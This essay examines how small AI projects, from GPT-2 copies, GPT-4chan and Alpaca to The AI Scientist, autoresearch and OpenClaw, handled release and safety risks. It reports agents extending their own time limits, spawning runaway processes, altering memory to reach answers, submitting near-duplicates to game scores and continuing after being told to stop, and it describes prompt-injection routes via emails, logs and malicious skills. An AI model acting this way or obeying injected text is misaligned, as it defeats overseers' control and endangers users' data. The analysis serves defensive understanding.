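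Gokaslan and Cohen, the Brown students, had emailed GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions and got no reply, and they never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy staff. Leahy had announced his release date publicly, which looked like a stunt but gave people three weeks to argue with him. The Brown students had less reason to announce a date, because Google's team had asked them to publish quietly. After the controversy over Leahy, the team didn't want headlines about Google giving away computing power for dangerous models.

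### The argument that restraint is futile

Many researchers thought it was pointless for OpenAI to withhold GPT-2. They reasoned that if one group holds a model back and another publishes an equivalent, attackers get it anyway, and the first group's caution only hinders honest researchers. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead developer, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because defenders couldn't prepare for models they couldn't study.

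When several teams can build a model, the most permissive one determines whether it gets published, and one team's caution makes little difference. If ten teams can build it and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If one team decides not to publish, the chance falls only to 61%. With fifty such teams, it is over 99%.

But if a shared norm halves every team's chance of publishing, the chance that at least one of ten teams publishes falls from 65% to 40%. Essentially this argument persuaded Leahy that his example might matter, even though his own model made no difference.

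Some evidence suggests that such a norm formed, at least among companies. Hugging Face announced in May 2019 that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem. The chip-maker NVIDIA published the code for a model more than five times GPT-2's size but withheld the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity.

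Courtesy and fear of bad publicity are less effective at restraining students. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy had made copying GPT-2 more attractive, since it was "much cooler to do something scary". Google had far more practical influence than any norm. Leahy had nearly given up for lack of computing power when Google staff offered him a bigger machine. Gokaslan said Google wanted people to publish work that ran on its own chips. Google could easily have delayed both copies of GPT-2, though Gokaslan thought he could have found the computing power elsewhere.

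Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. Attackers had to wait about four to seven months longer to download a model like the largest GPT-2. The value of that delay depends on how people used it, and OpenAI and its partners used it to study detection and misuse. Defenders didn't have to wait for a public release, because Zellers emailed the largest Grover to researchers who asked for it. He vetted them only by looking up their names on Google.

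The futility argument is also partly self-fulfilling. When Zellers's team published the largest Grover in September, it cited the other large models that were already public. An OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the company's final release. OpenAI still kept to its planned staged release to give later developers a complete example of the procedure. By November, more than two months after the Brown copy appeared, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had therefore probably overestimated the danger of this particular model, but that doesn't settle whether developers should withhold a more dangerous one.

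### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a model that he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model, on messages from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist and antisemitic posts are common. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports that he used 3.3 million threads. *Automated Trolling*, a University of Pittsburgh teaching case, says the messages came from a public dataset that academics had released in 2020.

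Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ as if they were people. The bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. Users eventually realized they were dealing with a bot because it posted so often and all over the board. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford PhD student, reported in The Gradient (2022) that Kilcher published the trained model on Hugging Face along with his video, and that people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it.

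Kilcher made separate decisions to post on 4chan and to publish the model. Before publishing, he ran the model through a standard set of tests and wrote a model card, in which he warned that it was very likely to produce hate speech and recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits. The warning was good, but 4chan's users never saw it, and Kilcher had already done what it advised against. Kurenkov found that the text discussions on the project's public chat server covered the technical work at length but contained nothing about ethics or possible harm.

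GPT-4chan scored slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and Kilcher presented it as the more truthful model. Kurenkov pointed out that both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Training on gibberish might also have raised the score by making the answers more random.

Hugging Face at first left the model up. On the model's discussion page, KCramer asked in *Decision to Post* why Kilcher had thought it a good idea to let the bots post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, added that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. She proposed that researchers should have to register and describe their plans before getting the model, as they do for some medical data. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the company disapproved of the 4chan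 experiment but thought the model could help research, citing the TruthfulQA result as one reason. The company had required clear warnings and switched off the feature that let visitors try the model on the page.

Under pressure from users, Hugging Face rushed out a feature for restricting access to models, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled downloads completely. By then, one user had uploaded a copy to the Internet Archive and posted the link in the discussion where users were arguing about the model, so readers of that discussion could still find a copy.

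Hugging Face also had a chance to act earlier. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, when the access feature wasn't ready, and an employee later conceded that the company should probably have asked him to wait. But Kilcher could have limited access without the feature by giving the model only to researchers who contacted him, as he did with the logs of his bots' conversations.

On 21 June, the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated an open letter condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers and developers signed it. The letter accepted that someone might have good reason to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. It mainly complained that Kilcher had deceptively posted hateful messages without identifying the author as a bot. Dustin Tran of Google Brain agreed that the unrestricted deployment was wrong, but Analytics India Magazine's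 *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him objecting to "a condemnation letter against a single independent researcher" and asking for something more civil.

Kilcher had answered much of this earlier in June. He called the project a prank and said that people on /pol/ expected both bots and foul language. He asked his critics for a concrete example of harm that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words couldn't have caused. He added that he had not published the code for the bots, and that most websites would block such automatic posting.

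Kilcher's comparison with existing models is partly persuasive, since GPT-J and the dataset were both public and a capable programmer could have built the same thing. Still, the project had taken him about three months, and his release meant that nobody else had to do the training. His demand for a concrete victim is weaker, because harm from thousands of anonymous posts is spread thinly over many readers and would be nearly impossible to trace. Neither argument excuses the bots, since Kilcher himself put 30,000 machine-written posts in front of readers who hadn't agreed to take part.

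### Alpaca

Nine months after the letter, Liang co-authored a release that raised some of the same questions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that five Stanford PhD students and three professors made for less than $600. They started with 175 example tasks written by people and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 more with answers, for under $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on these examples, which took three hours on eight rented processors and cost under $100.

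The price excludes the most expensive part, Meta's training of LLaMA. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the professors, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance probably came from LLaMA (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT with less than $600*, 2023).

In a blind comparison, the five students preferred Alpaca's answers in 90 cases and those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 89. This small test measured usefulness. For safety, the team mostly listed problems it had noticed, including toxic language, stereotypes and frequent false statements, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. In the project's README, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the team acknowledged that it had not yet trained the model to be safe.

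Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence excluded commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. They published the data and code at once and asked Meta for guidance on releasing the weights. Their public demo used OpenAI's content filter and a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in the text that helps others recognise it as Alpaca's.

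Unlike Kilcher, the team explained in writing why it thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Some of its reasoning is a bit circular. In its announcement, the team argued that releasing the data, code and weights added little risk because it was already publishing the recipe, which was simple, but publishing the recipe was also its choice. A better defence is that the method came largely from an earlier paper and other groups were working on the same idea. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told the student newspaper that "somebody was going to be the first". This is the futility argument again, and it was probably true here because the project cost only a few hundred dollars.

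On 21 March, about a week after the launch, the team shut down the demo, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The team also said the demo had mostly served its purpose. AI Business' *That Was Fast* (2023) confirmed that the data and training code were still available.

The Stanford Daily reported that more than 2,400 users had made their own copies of the code by 2 April. Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, had published a variant called Alpaca-LoRA, which had a live demo on Hugging Face and could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. The public could therefore still chat with something very like Alpaca, but no longer with the version that Stanford could filter and watermark. Closing the demo was still sensible, because the university stopped serving bad answers to casual visitors and researchers lost almost nothing.

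The team later published only the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, so users needed a copy of LLaMA to reconstruct the model. Meta was then giving LLaMA to researchers case by case. This let eight people at a university rely on Meta's vetting instead of doing their own, but the safeguard was only as effective as Meta's control over access to LLaMA's weights.

### nanochat and the price of an old model

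Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a teaching project called nanochat on 13 October 2025. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code cover every step of making a small chatbot, from preparing the text to the web page for talking to it. With the launch version, a user could train a model that held a simple conversation in four hours on a rented machine with eight processors, for $100. Willison (2025) noted that training a model that beat GPT-2 took twelve hours, or about $290 at the same rate.

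Karpathy reported in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that by 29 January 2026 he could train a model to match GPT-2's performance in 3.04 hours for about $73. He estimated that OpenAI's training run in 2019 had cost $43,000, from 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour. The price had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. By 4 March, Karpathy and another contributor had cut the time to about two hours, and the project's README, *nanochat*, lists the cost as $48.

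The claim holds up, but it is narrower than it sounds. The arithmetic is correct, and the instructions are public, so anyone who rents the machine can check the result. "GPT-2 performance" means beating GPT-2's average score on 22 standard tests, which the January model did by less than 1% (0.2585 against 0.2565). Nobody tested whether it writes equally convincing propaganda, which was OpenAI's worry in 2019. The price covers a single successful run, not the many experiments it took to find the right settings, and the timing excludes pauses for evaluation.

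In 2019, OpenAI spent nine months deciding whether it could safely publish GPT-2. Building a model of similar ability is now a class exercise, and Karpathy compares talking to the result with talking to a kindergartener. A rule that demanded special care for every model with 1.5 billion parameters would mostly apply to harmless student work. Parameter count is also a poor guide to ability. The Stanford students who built Alpaca had almost no preference between it and text-davinci-003, although Alpaca has only 7 billion parameters, which Taori and colleagues considered surprisingly few. A small project can better judge how much caution it needs by looking at what its model can do and what people can already download.

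Falling training costs also limit how long withholding a model can work. At Karpathy's rate, a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $64,000 in three years, and many university groups could then afford to copy it. Costs might fall more slowly for other models, since hobbyists have competed specifically to train GPT-2 faster. But the number of people who could publish a copy grows every year and, as in the example of the ten teams, a larger group makes it more likely that someone will. A developer who withholds a model therefore only gains time, and should have some idea of how people will use that time.

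The number of parameters also doesn't measure what the surrounding software allows a model to do. For example, nanochat lets its model run Python code. The damage such a feature could do depends mainly on how well the program isolates the code.

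## Research agents that write and run their own code: The AI Scientist and autoresearch

Running code that a language model has written is riskier when a program does it hundreds of times with nobody watching. Two public research tools work this way. Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, and academics at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia released The AI Scientist in August 2024. It attempts a machine-learning study from the idea to the finished paper. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) lets an agent work overnight on one narrow task, improving a small language model. Sakana is a company, but it published its code much as a student group would, with a paper, a README and a warning.

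### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

A user starts with a template, which is a small working experiment, such as code that trains a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe what the program then does:

1. *Ideas.* A language model proposes research ideas, each with a plan for experiments and its own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
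2. *Experiments.* Aider, an open-source coding assistant that uses the same language model, edits the template's code, and the program runs it. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. After each experiment it takes notes and plans the next one, for up to five rounds.
3. *Write-up.* Aider draws the figures and fills in a blank conference paper section by section. The program searches for references in up to 20 rounds.
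4. *Review.* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores the paper using a conference's guidelines for reviewers.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the best papers of the four models the team tried. It turned 154 ideas on three topics into 83 papers, at roughly $10 to $15 each. Their average scores were between 3.4 and 4.1 on a scale where 6 means "weak accept". The program sometimes invented results, including a table of experiments it had never run, and Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the papers as hints. The automated reviewer doesn't reliably catch such problems. It accepted 31% of the papers that a real conference had rejected, compared with an estimated 17% for human reviewers.

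Sakana AI published the code for version 2 in April 2025. This version needs only a broad topic instead of a template. It uses *tree search*, trying several versions of an experiment in parallel and developing the promising ones further. A March 2026 article in *Nature* covered both versions. Sakana AI says the papers got better as the underlying language models improved, but it used the automated reviewer to measure their quality.

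### Code without a sandbox

The experiments are the risky step because the program runs whatever code Aider has written. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing" and reported the problems that resulted. In one run, the language model added a command that made the experiment script restart itself, and processes piled up until a person stepped in. In another, it changed the code to save a copy of the model being trained after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte. When some experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. It also imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which contain code written by strangers that runs with the user's own access.

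The team didn't report harm to anyone else, but a terabyte of useless files on a shared university server could fill a disk that other students need.

Lu and colleagues also saw a benefit in the lack of guardrails. They had forgotten to create a results folder in one template, and in every run that produced a paper, the agent detected the error and fixed it. This is a reasonable argument for letting an agent edit its own experiment, but the agent could have made the same repair inside a sandbox.

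The AI Scientist paper recommends running the program in a *container* (a sealed-off environment with its own files and software), blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and limiting storage. This advice fits the incidents well. A storage limit would have stopped the buildup of saved models early, and a container can also limit the number of processes. Anyone using a hosted model would also have to allow access to that model's API.

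The README of *The AI Scientist* warns near the top: "Caution! This codebase will execute LLM-written code." It lists dangerous packages, web access and runaway processes as risks, and includes instructions to use the software "at your own discretion", run it in a container and restrict web access. This is much more useful than a bare "run at your own risk", because readers learn what could go wrong and what to do about it.

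However, the installation instructions that follow set the program up directly on the user's machine, with no protection. The README covers containers only in its last section, which points to a ready-made, volunteer-contributed container in a folder called "experimental". This setup provides only part of what the paper recommends. The example command shares only the templates folder, which protects the user's other files, but it sets no limit on internet access or storage. It also passes in the user's OpenAI key, which AI-written code in the container could read.

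The warning probably helps least the people who need it most. An experienced programmer who can set up a container would likely have used one anyway, while a first-year student who doesn't know what "containerize" means may skip the sentence. The other users of a shared server never see it. Sakana could have made the container the default and let experts switch it off. Containers that need a graphics processor are awkward to set up, but having one team solve that problem is more efficient than leaving it to every user.

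The team's account of the sandbox changed two years later. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects stories of AI systems that surprised their developers, and its co-authors include Cong Lu and Jeff Clune from the original team. In the chapter on The AI Scientist, the team states that the program ran its code "within a controlled sandbox" and had a two-hour budget, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 description, "minimal direct sandboxing". They could both be true if the team isolated the whole machine and put few restrictions in the program itself. But the 2024 description was written closer to the events, and it is the one that applies to the software people downloaded.

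### Whether the program broke any rules

In its announcement, Sakana AI presented the incidents as "bloopers" and wrote that the program had been "modifying and launching its own execution script". Mowshowitz's *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024) treats them as a harmless example of a serious problem called *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as computing power, because those things help with almost any goal. Mowshowitz thought sandboxing was the bare minimum for AI-written code.

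When the post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, a commenter called nostalgebraist looked through the published code and disagreed. The program keeps the experiment in one file and the code that runs it in another. The model's job is to edit the experiment file, and Sakana's screenshot of the extended time limit appears to show a change to that file. The published prompts did not mention the time limit or tell the model to leave it alone.

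Nostalgebraist had a similar explanation for the script that relaunched itself. The prompt told the model that "we will run" a certain command after each change, then insisted in capital letters that the change must use this command format. The model seems to have taken this to mean that it should put the command in the code. It gained nothing from the terabyte of saved models and was simply being wasteful. In nostalgebraist's view, none of this violated a restriction, because "There was no sandbox" and no known rule against changing the limit.

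The objection involves some guesswork. The screenshots don't match the published logs, and the time limit they show seems to come from an earlier version of the code, which might have contained a note about leaving the limit alone. Still, the objection is mostly convincing, and the incidents are weak evidence that the model wanted resources or knew it was getting around a restriction.

They are better evidence that an agent may well change a limit that gets in the way of its task if it can edit the file containing that limit. Another commenter compared the model to a junior engineer who gets a failing test to pass by raising the time limit. That engineer isn't plotting anything, but a sensible manager still wouldn't let them set their own limits. Whatever the reason the runaway script started, it also needed a person to stop it.

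In the published version, the time limit is in the file that runs the experiments, which the model isn't supposed to edit. This is an improvement, but the experiment code runs with the user's permissions, so without a sandbox it could still overwrite that file.

Google DeepMind, a frontier lab with a larger staff than most small projects, ran into the same difficulty with FunSearch. The system has a language model write programs that attempt mathematical problems, then scores them automatically. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch once found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to reach.

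### Sending AI-written papers to reviewers

The team was more careful when an experiment involved outsiders. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes submitting three papers written by version 2 of the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed in advance, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the experiment. Reviewers knew that AI might have written 3 of the 43 submissions, but not which ones. The team sent only three to avoid overburdening the reviewers, and it agreed beforehand to withdraw any that were accepted.

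One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that the organisers would probably have accepted it. The other two fell short. This was a modest success, because such workshops accept 60–70% of submissions and people had picked the three papers from a larger set. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

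These precautions made the experiment more careful than GPT-4chan, which nobody on the message board had agreed to. They also took little effort. A hobbyist has no ethics board but can still write to the organisers, limit the number of submissions and promise to withdraw them.

The agreement covered only this experiment. Lu and colleagues had already warned that automatic submissions could overwhelm peer review. Someone with the public code could generate a hundred papers for $1,500, at $15 each, and submit them without telling anyone they were AI-generated. Sakana AI watermarks its own papers and recommends that others do the same, but it can't force them to.

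### Karpathy's overnight loop

Autoresearch is much simpler than The AI Scientist. According to the README, only three files matter:

| File | What it contains | Who edits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `prepare.py` | Downloads the training text and scores the models | Nobody |
| `train.py` | The model and its training procedure | The agent |
| `program.md` | Written instructions for the agent | The user |

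The user opens a coding agent, such as Claude or Codex, in the project's folder and asks it to read `program.md`. The agent edits `train.py`, trains a model for five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved, goes back to the previous version if not, and then repeats the process. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 while the user sleeps.

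The score is *bits per byte*, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every byte of the text a probability of one half would score 1. Every run lasts five minutes, so the agent can fairly compare a large, slow model with a small, fast one on the same machine.

*Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces a chart of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 changes. One change halved the amount of text the model processed before each update, to fit more updates into five minutes. The caption says that every change the agent kept had helped. That overstates the result, because the score varies a little by chance. If none of the changes had any effect, luck alone would produce about four new best scores in 83 attempts. Fifteen is well above that, so most of the improvements were probably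 real.

Karpathy also left the loop running for two days. It carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to O'Reilly, a technical publisher. Verdent's *What is autoresearch* reports that the 20 changes cut the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy and other volunteers had already spent weeks speeding up the training code. By early April, within about a month of its release, the project had 66,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes) and 9,600 copies, known as forks.

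### "Disable all permissions"

The README tells users to start their agent in the project's folder "(and disable all permissions)". Karpathy must mean the permission prompts, the requests for approval that a coding agent normally shows before it runs a command, because an agent with no permissions couldn't edit `train.py` or run anything. With the prompts off, an agent left running overnight can do anything the user's account can do. An experienced programmer will understand this, but a beginner might think that disabling permissions makes the agent safer.

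Switching the prompts off means nobody has to wake up every five minutes to approve a command. A person who approves a hundred commands in a row probably isn't reading them anyway. But sandboxes are meant for running commands that nobody has checked, and the README doesn't mention one. It also has no warning like Sakana's. The closest thing is the project's MIT licence, whose standard text disclaims liability.

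The README marks `prepare.py` as a file not to modify, but Failure-First's *Autoresearch autonomous agent analysis*, from a group that sells security services, points out that only written instructions enforce the project's limits. An agent that edited the scoring code in `prepare.py` could report a better score without building a better model. The agent could also get around the five-minute limit, because the training loop that has to stop on time is in `train.py`, where the agent may change anything. The same arrangement led to the time-limit incident with The AI Scientist. The user can at least review the saved changes in the morning, which is fairly easy because the agent's work is kept in one short file.

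Agents don't always follow written instructions. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) reports on teams of four to six Claude agents that worked in a similar loop and submitted their findings for scoring. The agents submitted near-copies of the same work to exploit randomness in the scores. The researchers told them mid-run to stop, but they continued. Nostalgebraist's defence of The AI Scientist doesn't work here, because these agents ignored an explicit instruction.

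Prompt injection is less of a danger for autoresearch than for an agent that reads its user's email, because autoresearch's agent mostly works with its own files. But an attacker could still publish a fork with malicious instructions in `program.md`, and the agent would follow them with its permission prompts switched off. Reading the file before running the agent takes a few minutes and removes most of this risk.

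Training logs are harder to check. An agent reads them to find out why a run crashed, and they can contain text printed by any package the code uses. *LogJack* tested a similar attack by planting malicious commands in the logs read by agents that repair cloud services. Each of eight models faced 32 attacks five times under each set of instructions. Under the set for which the summary gives rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command word for word, while the worst model did so 86.2% of the time. These rates probably overstate the risk for autoresearch, because outsiders can write to a cloud service's logs much more easily than to the logs of a training run at home. But the choice of model still matters a great deal, and the autoresearch README lets people use "your Claude/Codex or whatever you want".

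### Whether a small project needs a risk assessment

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. Karpathy's agent also did AI research, improving a training procedure that people had already worked on. The README describes no formal assessment of the risk of publishing the agent.

There is a strong case that autoresearch didn't need safety testing before release. Training a model to match GPT-2 takes about two hours on eight processors, nearly 200 times the computing used in one five-minute autoresearch run on a single processor. The models autoresearch produces are therefore much weaker than GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless. Most of the system's skill comes from the coding agent, and if that agent is Claude or Codex, a frontier lab has already tested the model behind it. The loop is also too simple to keep secret,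 since any competent programmer could spend an afternoon writing a program that changes something, measures the result and keeps the change if it's better.

An 11% saving on one training run is also very different from doubling a company's pace. A lab's researchers have to choose problems, build datasets and decide which results to believe, and autoresearch automates none of that. There is no point in testing whether Karpathy's code can help build biological weapons.

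The counterargument is that the loop works on anything with a file to edit and a score to improve, not just a small model. Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, used it on Liquid, the company's software for building web pages. O'Reilly reports that pages rendered 53% faster after 93 automatic changes.

The two-day run also suggests that improvements found in small experiments carry over to larger training runs. Karpathy almost certainly used experiments much shorter than two hours, because completing 700 two-hour experiments in 48 hours would have required about 29 machines working at once. The changes they produced still sped up the full two-hour run. A lab can likewise use small experiments to find improvements for a large model. Karpathy also encourages users to add more agents and look for the instructions that give "the fastest research progress".

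A better agent may find more ways to cheat as well as more improvements. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play NetHack, an old computer game, with help from a language model. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon, and it succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier systems. It did this by staying on the first level and eating a mould that caused hallucinations, so that monsters changed their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents in the same environment never found this trick.

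The loop does carry over to frontier labs, but publishing it hardly helps them. A lab could easily write its own, and should count the loop's effect under its own threshold. A hobbyist with one processor won't reach that threshold by downloading a few hundred lines of code. A small project like autoresearch therefore needs someone to check what the agent's code can access, rather than a lab's capability tests. This mostly means providing a sandbox and keeping the limits and scoring code where the agent can't change them.

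It also needs someone to ask what would happen if the score went up a lot. A language model trained for five minutes would predict text slightly better. But the same loop could reward a program for breaking into computers. Lu and colleagues gave a more extreme example, in which a research agent with access to a robotic biology laboratory creates a dangerous virus without its user intending it. In such cases, using one processor and a small budget wouldn't justify skipping the assessment, because the danger comes from the task rather than the model's size.

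Nobody is in a good position to judge the combined effect of thousands of forks. The companies that host the coding agents see only part of the activity, because some users run open-weight models at home.

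## OpenClaw: a hobby project used by a mass public

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw in November 2025 as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's computer and takes requests by chat message. Someone on a train can text it to find a file on their computer at home, answer an email or change a restaurant booking. Steinberger first named it Clawdbot and then Moltbot, as SecurityWeek recounts, so reports from early 2026 use three names for the same software.

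Within weeks, OpenClaw was one of the most widely used agents. By mid-February 2026, it had 200,000 stars on GitHub, about three times as many as autoresearch had in April. The security company AISLE, which reported the 200,000 figure, also said that 3,400 proposed code changes were waiting for review. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 2,151 changes to the code in December 2025 and 16,832 in May 2026, which is more than 500 a day and too many for a handful of volunteers to read carefully.

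AISLE wrote that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were checking it for flaws. AISLE sells such checks, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but events in the first few months mostly supported it.

### What happens when a user sends a message

Suppose a user texts the agent, "Ask the dentist to move my appointment to Thursday." The message first reaches the *gateway*, a program that runs continuously on the user's computer and connects the agent to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. The gateway passes the message to a language model the user has chosen, since OpenClaw doesn't include one.

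To send an email, the model has to reply with a request to use a *tool*. OpenClaw carries out the request and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which analyzes the code as of February, lists tools for running commands and controlling a web browser. Together, these let the agent do most of what its owner could do at the keyboard.

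The agent's *memory* is a set of text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes long-term notes, daily logs, and files that set the agent's personality and rules. The model receives the personality and rules with every message. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions, so it can note that the user prefers Thursdays and use that note next month.

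By default, the gateway also prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, so the agent can notice the dentist's reply without being asked. In February the feature was unreliable, and Shapira and colleagues found that their agents still mostly waited for instructions.

A skill can let the agent do a new job, such as using a particular booking site. It may also include scripts, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026). Users get skills that other users have posted on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry.

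### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The agent in the dentist example already has everything an attacker needs. It can read the user's private mailbox, it can send messages, and it reads emails from strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection. An attacker could email it an instruction to send back the latest password reset message, and the attack succeeds if the agent complies even once.

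The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text written by strangers, and can send data out. Removing any one of the three stops strangers from using the agent to steal data, because it would then have nothing private to leak, no way to receive their instructions, or no way to send them what it found.

But people want a personal assistant because it can do all three. Stopping an agent from sending data out also takes more than switching off email, because an agent that can open web pages can put a password into a web address and visit it. Some attacks, such as an injected instruction to delete the user's photos, work just as well on an agent that can't send anything.

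OpenClaw's tools and memory make the problem worse. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) points out that the tools reach the computer's files, command line and applications, so a bad instruction can affect much more than the mailbox. Memory can also delay an attack. The tests in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* include planting malicious text in one conversation, restarting the gateway, and then making a harmless request to see whether the text still affects the agent. The victim of such an attack may find nothing suspicious in the messages from the day it takes effect.

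### The first failures

In late January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, searched for OpenClaw's control page on a search engine for internet-connected devices and found hundreds of installations. Eight of those he checked by hand had no password protection, so any visitor could read the owner's settings and run commands. OpenClaw trusted connections from the user's own machine, and one common way of putting it online made every visitor's connection seem to come from that machine.

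Two security companies soon reported much larger numbers from automated scans. Censys counted 21,639 installations reachable from the internet on 31 January, and SecurityScorecard counted more than 135,000 in February. These totals include any installation an attacker could find, even if it required a password, while O'Reilly's eight were open to anyone. The February figure is probably higher mainly because more people had installed OpenClaw by then, though a scan can also count a machine twice if its address changes.

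A second flaw also affected users who kept their gateway off the internet, because the attack connected through their own browser. The gateway uses a *token*, a secret string that works like a password. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that a malicious web page could steal this token, connect to the victim's gateway, switch off the safety controls and run commands, all after the victim did no more than follow a link.

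Researchers at the company DepthFirst found this flaw. OpenClaw fixed it in late January, a few days before the public disclosure on 3 February, which was quick for a volunteer project. The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

On 1 February, Koi Security reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, nearly one in eight. Almost all belonged to a single campaign. Many looked like useful add-ons but told the user to first install a "prerequisite", which was a program that steals passwords. Koi counted listings, so its figure doesn't show how many people fell for them.

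Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a different owner and a much simpler flaw. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January, and many OpenClaw users let their agents join. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database, which held private messages, 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million tokens for agents' accounts. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's report.

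Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents it saw, nearly 90 agents each on average, so registrations are a poor measure of how many people took part. The leak was still serious, because someone with write access could have put a prompt injection into posts read by thousands of agents, each with access to its owner's computer.

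### Sixty-five thousand skills

ClawHub kept growing after the malicious skills were discovered. According to Xiong and Zhang of Monash University in Australia, it had 33,399 listings on 20 March 2026 and 65,175 on 22 June. By June, 77.86% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. At five minutes each, one person would need about 5,400 hours to read every listing, or more than two and a half years of full-time work.

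Users usually can't tell whether anyone has examined a skill. Many people use software without rating it, and the median skill had 515 downloads, so a skill with no stars may still have been read.

Xiong and Zhang also searched the skills' text for signs of 12 sensitive abilities, such as running commands or reading passwords, and found at least one in 85.06% of the skills they could read. This mostly shows how much power skills call for, because the search matched patterns such as web addresses and could not tell what a skill would do. Running commands is also normal for a skill that converts video files, for example.

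With so few human reviewers, ClawHub relies on three automated scanners. One uses a language model to read the skill, another looks for suspicious patterns in the files, and the third is VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs. A ClawHub scan page, *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026), notes that ClawHub's own scanner does not run the skill. It can therefore miss a skill whose instructions look harmless but lead to a harmful download.

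The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. To find out which was right, Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their disagreements, the two flagged 69 as needing a closer look.

| Scanner | Share of human-flagged skills it caught | Share of its flags that the humans agreed with |
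| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |
| Pattern search | 21.67% | 74.84% |

Using all three together still leaves gaps. Among the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%.

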